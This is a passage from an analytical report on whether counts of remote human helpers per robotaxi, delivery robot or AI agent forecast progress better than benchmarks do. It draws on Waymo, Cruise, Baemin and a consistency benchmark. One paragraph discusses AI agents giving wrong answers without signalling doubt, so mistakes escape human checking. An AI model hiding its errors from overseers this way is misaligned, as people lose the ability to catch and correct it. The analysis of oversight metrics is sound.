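| Rates of wrong answers and missed requests | Shows whether the company is saving labour by accepting mistakes | Have an outsider review random samples of answers and of driving without help |

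A company might average 1,600 cars on the road and 70 support workers on duty, or about 23 cars per worker. Over a 91-day quarter, the cars would drive for about 3.5 million hours and the staff would be on duty for about 153,000. If the staff spent 60,000 of those hours helping cars, they would be busy 39% of the time, and each car would use about one minute of help per hour of driving. If the company then bought 1,000 more cars and left them parked, none of these figures would change.

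Quarterly totals would also meet most of the companies' objections. An auditor could inspect the detailed logs in confidence and publish only the totals some weeks later. Competitors would not see which junctions caused trouble, and attackers would not learn how many people were on duty on a given night.

Companies already keep much of the evidence an auditor would need. Aurora starts recording as soon as a specialist opens its remote assistance tool, and May Mobility records its assistants' screens for the whole shift. Waymo logs every interaction, and its system tracks which assistants are available. But May Mobility permanently deletes its logs after a set period, so an audit rule would have to specify how long companies must keep their records.

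Waymo has already let an outside auditor examine its remote assistance programme. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's centres, where it examined training and daily operations and checked whether staff were assisting the cars or driving them remotely. Waymo does not mention any check of how many requests its staff handled, but the same auditor could count them from the logs.

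Checking the answers would not take long. If one answer in 1,000 were wrong, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. At 30 seconds each, one person could review them in 25 hours. Detecting an error rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 answers and 250 hours. Missed requests would take longer to find, because they leave no session to review.

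## Does the staffing ratio forecast progress better than benchmarks do?

Benchmarks usually indicate earlier what AI will be able to do, but a staffing ratio is better evidence of whether a service can already run with little human help. The ratio might also help forecast how far such a service will spread. Nobody can check that properly yet, because doing so requires a series of figures and Waymo has published only one.

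A useful indicator of progress has to pass four tests. It should measure what people want to know, which here is the system's autonomy. It should change before the progress is obvious from other evidence. It should be hard for a company to improve the figure without improving the system. Outsiders should be able to get the figure regularly, for more than one company.

| Test | Staffing ratio | Benchmarks | California's disengagement reports, until 2026 |
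|---|---|---|---|
| Measures autonomy? | Partly: it reflects real work, but also fleet size, tools and rules | Partly: ability on set tasks, away from real customers | Poorly: takeovers in test cars, without remote help |
| Changes early? | No: a company must first deploy the system and then change its shifts | Yes: often within weeks of a model's release | Yes: during testing |
| Hard to game? | No: a company can recount its workers or supervise less | Partly: private questions help | No: companies judged which takeovers counted |
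| Available? | Rarely | Yes, for most leading models | Yes, every year |

### The gap between a high score and a dependable system

Google researchers measured a kind of unreliability that ordinary benchmark scores don't show. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill with different details. The researchers ran each question six times, then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a group four times.

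The five best models got 96 to 98% of questions right on a single try, but on average they would have got every question right in only 86% of groups of 16. The mistakes cluster on certain questions; if they fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Trying again would not fix those, so a person would have to step in.

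A staffing ratio can keep showing progress when a benchmark score is close to its maximum, because support staff often handle the errors that remain. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions a day and a person corrects every mistake. At 97% accuracy the person makes 30 corrections a day, and at 99% only 10. The benchmark score has risen by two points, but the human work has fallen by two-thirds, so one person could look after about three times as many agents.

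But the person has to know which 30 answers are wrong. Kelly and colleagues used an AI judge to look for signs of doubt in the models' wrong answers. It found them in 39% of the failures it examined from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second AI judge found them in 26%, 10% and 6%, respectively. An agent that shows no doubt about a wrong answer does not request help. Its owner must either pay people to check all 1,000 answers or let the mistakes through, and letting them through would produce the better staffing ratio.

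The 86% figure does not estimate how often these models would need help in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model on a panel of earlier ones had answered wrongly. Mistakes in reading images also made up 73% of the wrong answers, and these would matter little to an agent that only writes code. People were not perfectly dependable either, answering 91% correctly when given one question from each group and no tools. That is below the best models' scores on a single try, but the researchers did not measure how consistent people were over repeated tries.

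A company's choice of settings also matters. When the researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort, so that it reasoned less before answering, its consistency score fell from 92% to 74%. A company that runs a model at low effort to save money may need far more support staff than it would expect from the published score.

### What benchmarks register first

Benchmarks produce results quickly because they can be run without customers. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% on Google's test of consistency, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 74%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 83% and GPT-6.2 Astra 92%. All four results appeared in November 2026, when Waymo's latest published count of assistants was nine months old.

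Benchmarks and contests also cover work that has no support staff to count. The recent advances that Kelly and colleagues list include gold-medal performance at the 2025 world finals of the main university programming contest and a computer-checked proof, in November 2026, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Nobody could have predicted either from a staffing ratio, because no deployed service in mathematics had a support team that might shrink.

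Some benchmarks may help to forecast staffing. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model that Anthropic has since replaced, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. If the risk of failure were the same for each extra minute of work, a model with a 50% chance on five-hour tasks would have an 80% chance on 1.6-hour tasks and a 99% chance on tasks of about four minutes. A company that wanted 99 jobs in 100 to need no repair could leave such a model unsupervised only on jobs that short.

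Under the same assumption, a model that could handle ten-hour tasks would fail half as often per hour of work. If each failure still took a person as long to fix, the company would need about half as much human help. The improvement would have appeared in METR's figure before any company changed its staffing.

In practice, the need for help might fall more slowly than benchmark scores suggest. Kelly and colleagues cite 2026 research which found that agents' consistency from run to run had improved more slowly than their average accuracy on several benchmarks. They also cite tests of office work and research engineering in which leading models often failed to finish jobs with many steps. One of these, GDPval (2025), uses tasks that people do for pay, which makes it closer to real use than a quiz, but grading a finished document does not show how long a customer would spend finding and fixing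 its mistakes. Users of Anthropic's coding agent also interrupt it for many reasons that a test of finished work would not record.

Developers can still train for a benchmark. Google's researchers published about a fifth of their questions and kept the other 432 private, which makes the answers harder to memorise. A staffing ratio has no such protection, because the company that wants a good figure also counts the staff.

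### California's disengagement reports

For years, the most widely available figures on human help for self-driving cars came from California. Companies testing there reported their miles and disengagements every year, so people could compare companies by miles per disengagement.

Comparing companies by miles per disengagement could be badly misleading. A commenter in *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, an online discussion started by calvinfo, cited 2024 scores of about 10,000 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 28,000 for Zoox as evidence that both companies' cars drove themselves. Taken literally, these unverified figures would make Zoox's cars nearly three times as good as Waymo's. But the forecast under discussion, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* by the roboticist Brooks (2026), puts Zoox roughly two years behind Waymo, which was also running a far larger driverless service.

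The two companies may have tested on different roads or judged differently which takeovers to report. The rule also covered only cars on testing permits, so as a company moved its best software into driverless service, those miles dropped out of the count. The remaining tests might involve new software or harder places, so a company could look worse because it had made progress.

Waymo could also look better by reporting fewer disengagements. *Self-Driving Cars May Always Need Human Attention, Cruise CEO Says* (Scott, 2022) reports that the Waymo operator who intervened about 30 times a day was sitting in the car, so the exclusion of remote help does not explain why Waymo reported so few disengagements. The company may have decided that drivers took over mostly as a precaution and that the car would have coped without them. That could be true, but it is difficult for an outsider to check.

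Disengagement counts did not include remote help. Cruise's remote assistance sessions in 2023 were more than a thousand times as frequent per mile as the disengagements it had reported for 2018. Anyone who used those disengagements to forecast remote help would have expected a robotaxi service with almost no support staff.

The figures that replaced these reports in April 2026, such as the number of immobilised cars, also cover driverless cars in commercial service, but they still exclude most remote advice. They start a new series, so nobody will be able to compare the number of immobilised cars in 2027 or 2028 with the disengagements of 2024, though a fall between 2027 and 2028 could be informative.

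### Seoul's delivery robots

Woowa Brothers, which runs the Korean food delivery service Baemin, has released figures for both its robots' autonomy and its staffing ratio. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company began with four robots in one district of Seoul in February 2025 and now has more than 20, which cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. One remote operator used to look after two or three robots and now looks after more than 20. *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026) gives an intermediate figure of more than ten robots per operator in April 2026.

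The 99.2% figure comes from a company announcement, apparently with no study behind it. The headline of Rojas (2026), *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, also says that staff steer the robots through every crosswalk, but the article gives no evidence for this. It says only that interventions on delivery robots in general tend to cluster at crossings, building sites and sudden obstacles.

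Even if staff dealt with every crossing, the robots could still score 99.2%. A robot that waits five minutes for permission and then crosses by itself covers no distance under human control, so the wait does not affect the score. The percentage also treats a short stretch that a person drove because the robot was cautious the same as one the robot could not have managed.

The distance figures give a rough estimate of how long people spend driving the robots. The robots cover about 7,000 kilometres a month by themselves. If that is 99.2% of the total, people drive them for the other 56 kilometres, which takes about 11 hours at a walking pace of 5 km/h. The service runs for 14 hours a day, or 420 hours a month, so one operator would spend less than 3% of that time driving. The operator would also spend time answering questions and watching stationary robots, but the company has not published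 how much.

At the same speed, covering 7,056 kilometres takes about 1,410 robot-hours. That time is spread over 420 hours of service, so only three or four robots would be moving at a typical moment. The operator is responsible for more than 20 robots, but most are probably standing still, waiting for an order or a customer.

Reports also differ on why the ratio rose. Lee reports that the company credits a change in its monitoring system, which gives operators a task only when a robot needs help, instead of having them watch every robot continuously. 변 reports that the company links the improvement to the robots' growing autonomy. Both probably contributed. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original level, and the average trip has become 17% longer, which suggests that the robots improved. But the early ratio of two or three robots per person reflected how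 many a person could watch at once, so the monitoring change would have raised it sharply even with the original software.

Kim Byung-oh, the head of the company's robotics laboratory, said in an August interview (전, 2026, *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*) that the robots already covered about 99% of their distance alone. An increase from 99.0% to 99.2% would cut the distance people drive by a fifth. That reduction is much too small to explain a doubling of the ratio since April, although some of that change may have come before August.

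One operator now covers the whole fleet, so the ratio cannot rise until the company buys more robots. Kim expects the business to become profitable at 2,000 to 3,000 robots nationwide, and the ratio would be much more informative at that size. Serve Robotics, an American company with more than 2,000 robots, has said that new software cut interventions by a third, according to Rojas. If each intervention took as long as before, one worker could look after up to 50% more robots. The announcement came before such a change could have appeared in a published staffing ratio, which is a good reason to prefer the intervention rate as an early indicator.

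### How forecasters have used human help

Rodney Brooks made a set of dated predictions in January 2018 and has reviewed them every year since. He predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service would let people choose where to get in and out, even within a limited area of a major American city. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo had something in San Francisco that looked and felt like such a service, but he did not consider it quite what people had promised, because remote staff were helping the cars.

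Whether Brooks was wrong by eight years therefore depends on how much help a driverless car may receive. The objection is fair about how autonomous the cars are. It is less useful for predicting effects on taxi drivers or city traffic, since a robotaxi that gets remote help for a minute an hour still has an empty driver's seat. Brooks changed his rule in mid-2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he agreed to count services like Waymo's as driverless, though he still excludes cars with a safety driver in a front seat or in a car following behind.

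He still predicts that fewer than 50 of the 100 largest American cities will have such services before 2028. Waymo had five in 2025 and planned to have ten by the end of 2026. It would need to expand fivefold in 2027 to reach 50, so the prediction looks safe. However, his argument relies on how fast Waymo has opened new cities and makes little use of the amount of remote help.

Waymo's fleet has grown even though its cars get help from staff. It had 1,500 cars in May 2025, according to Brooks, 3,000 in February 2026 and 4,000 by October. Brooks nevertheless expects the rate of human intervention to be "the key metric" for American robotaxis, because it will determine whether they make a profit.

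The ratio of remote assistants to cars seems unlikely to forecast progress better than benchmarks do, because Waymo, like Cruise, has already removed nearly all the labour of having a driver in every car. Halving its assistants' time would save only a little over one more percentage point of that labour. Scott recounts that when Reuters asked Kyle Vogt whether Cruise could one day remove its remote staff, he replied "Why?" and said that customers would feel reassured by having a person available. Companies might therefore always keep some assistants, so having none may be a poor test of whether the cars are autonomous.

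Brooks has a stronger case if interventions include physical work. Waymo uses an app called Honk to pay gig workers around $20 a visit for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. If a remote assistant costs $20 an hour, one visit costs as much as 120 half-minute answers. Profits could depend more on these rare visits than on the frequent requests that a remote staffing ratio reflects.

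Brooks also had an encounter with a Waymo car that shows how requests can understate the need for help. In November 2025, an empty car tried to squeeze past a delivery truck outside his house while the driver was unloading a pallet that stuck out past the truck's side. Brooks walked towards the car until it backed up, and stopped it twice more when it tried again. After a pause it turned round and left, which he took to mean that a remote worker had redirected it. If he was right, Waymo's records would show one request but not his three earlier interventions.

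In 2023, forecasters in online forums argued over what robotaxis implied about AI more broadly. Some asked why they couldn't hail a robotaxi if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) was close. Others replied that general intelligence might be easier to build than a robotaxi. One possible reason is that a research system can fail nine times out of ten and still produce a valuable result, while a taxi has to be right almost every time.

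Forecasters drew both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from Cruise. One extrapolated the growth in its mileage and projected that its cars would have driven nearly a trillion miles in total by the end of 2027, though he called this wildly speculative. Another briefly came to believe that robotaxis were easier than he had thought, but changed his mind after reading that Cruise had 1.5 workers per car and that its cars needed help every 2.5 to 5 miles.

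Neither figure produced a good forecast. Cruise closed, and at Waymo's February 2026 pace of about 4 million miles a week, driving a trillion miles would take about 4,800 years. The pessimist was right that Cruise was in trouble, but it failed after a crash and its dealings with regulators. He had also mistaken the 1.5 workers for remote operators, when most did other jobs. Waymo then built a much larger service whose cars still receive regular help.

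The claim that robotaxis could be harder than other kinds of AI has held up better. AI has since produced proofs that solve famous mathematical problems, while Waymo is still adding American cities a few at a time. Robotaxi staffing in 2023 would have been a poor predictor of AI's progress in mathematics by 2026. Using mathematical results to predict how many assistants Waymo needs would work equally poorly, because a proof has to be right only once and anyone can check it before using it.

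Company promises have done worse than any of these indicators. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives and others made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his scoring none has come true, even late.

### A forecast for 20,000 cars

Waymo's expansion is a chance to forecast staffing before the result is known. The company plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, and DiMauro reports that $5 billion it borrowed in October 2026 will partly fund them. The forecast applies the square-root rule to February's 70 assistants for 3,000 cars.

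With *b* = 2, the average number of busy assistants, *a*, satisfies *a* + 2√*a* = 70, so *a* is about 55, or 1.1 minutes of help per car per hour. If each car needs the same amount of help in a fleet of 20,000, *a* rises to 368 and the company needs the 406 assistants estimated earlier. If each car needs half as much help, *a* is 184 and the company needs 211 assistants.

| Cars | Assistants if each car needs the same help | Cars per assistant | Assistants if each car needs half the help | Cars per assistant |
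|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 91 | 44 | 49 | 82 |
| 8,000 | 172 | 47 | 91 | 88 |
| 20,000 | 406 | 49 | 211 | 95 |

Growth alone cannot raise the ratio above about 54.5 (3,000 divided by 55), the limit it approaches as the fleet becomes very large and spare workers become a tiny part of the total. On these assumptions, a ratio of 60 would mean that something besides fleet size had changed.

The ceiling of 54 depends on how quickly Waymo wants its assistants to answer. If it accepts more waiting, with *b* = 1, the 70 assistants imply a heavier load in February and the ceiling falls to 48. With *b* = 3, the implied load is lighter and the ceiling rises to 61. The calculation also assumes that Waymo runs one pool of assistants, counts cars and staff as it did in February, and does not face large bursts of requests.

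The riskiest assumption is that Waymo had about as many assistants in February as it needed. It may have hired early for its expansion or kept extra people on duty after the San Francisco power cut. If its assistants were busy only 30% of the time, the low end of the estimate for Cruise, the load was 21 instead of 55. Waymo could then run 20,000 cars with 164 assistants, or 122 cars each, by scheduling them more tightly, without improving its software. A ratio of 95 would therefore no longer show that the cars needed half as much help. Waymo could resolve this by publishing what share of their time on duty its assistants spend helping cars.

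Expansion could also reduce the number of cars per assistant. Waymo has not said when it might operate in cities that regularly get heavy snow, according to Brooks. If harder conditions raised the average need for help by half, 20,000 cars would require about 599 assistants, or one for every 33 cars. Easier driving would have the opposite effect. Brooks notes that Waymo pulled back from driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, so its cars may be doing different work than when it published its figures in February.

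Waymo expects its requests per mile to keep falling, so a ratio above 49 seems more likely than one below it unless the new cities prove much harder. But a count published at the end of 2027 would be too late to forecast anything about the fleet of 20,000. A count at 8,000 cars, which Waymo hopes to reach by the end of 2026, would be more useful. The two cases in the table already differ at that size, with 47 and 88 cars per assistant, and the count would come a year before the end of 2027.
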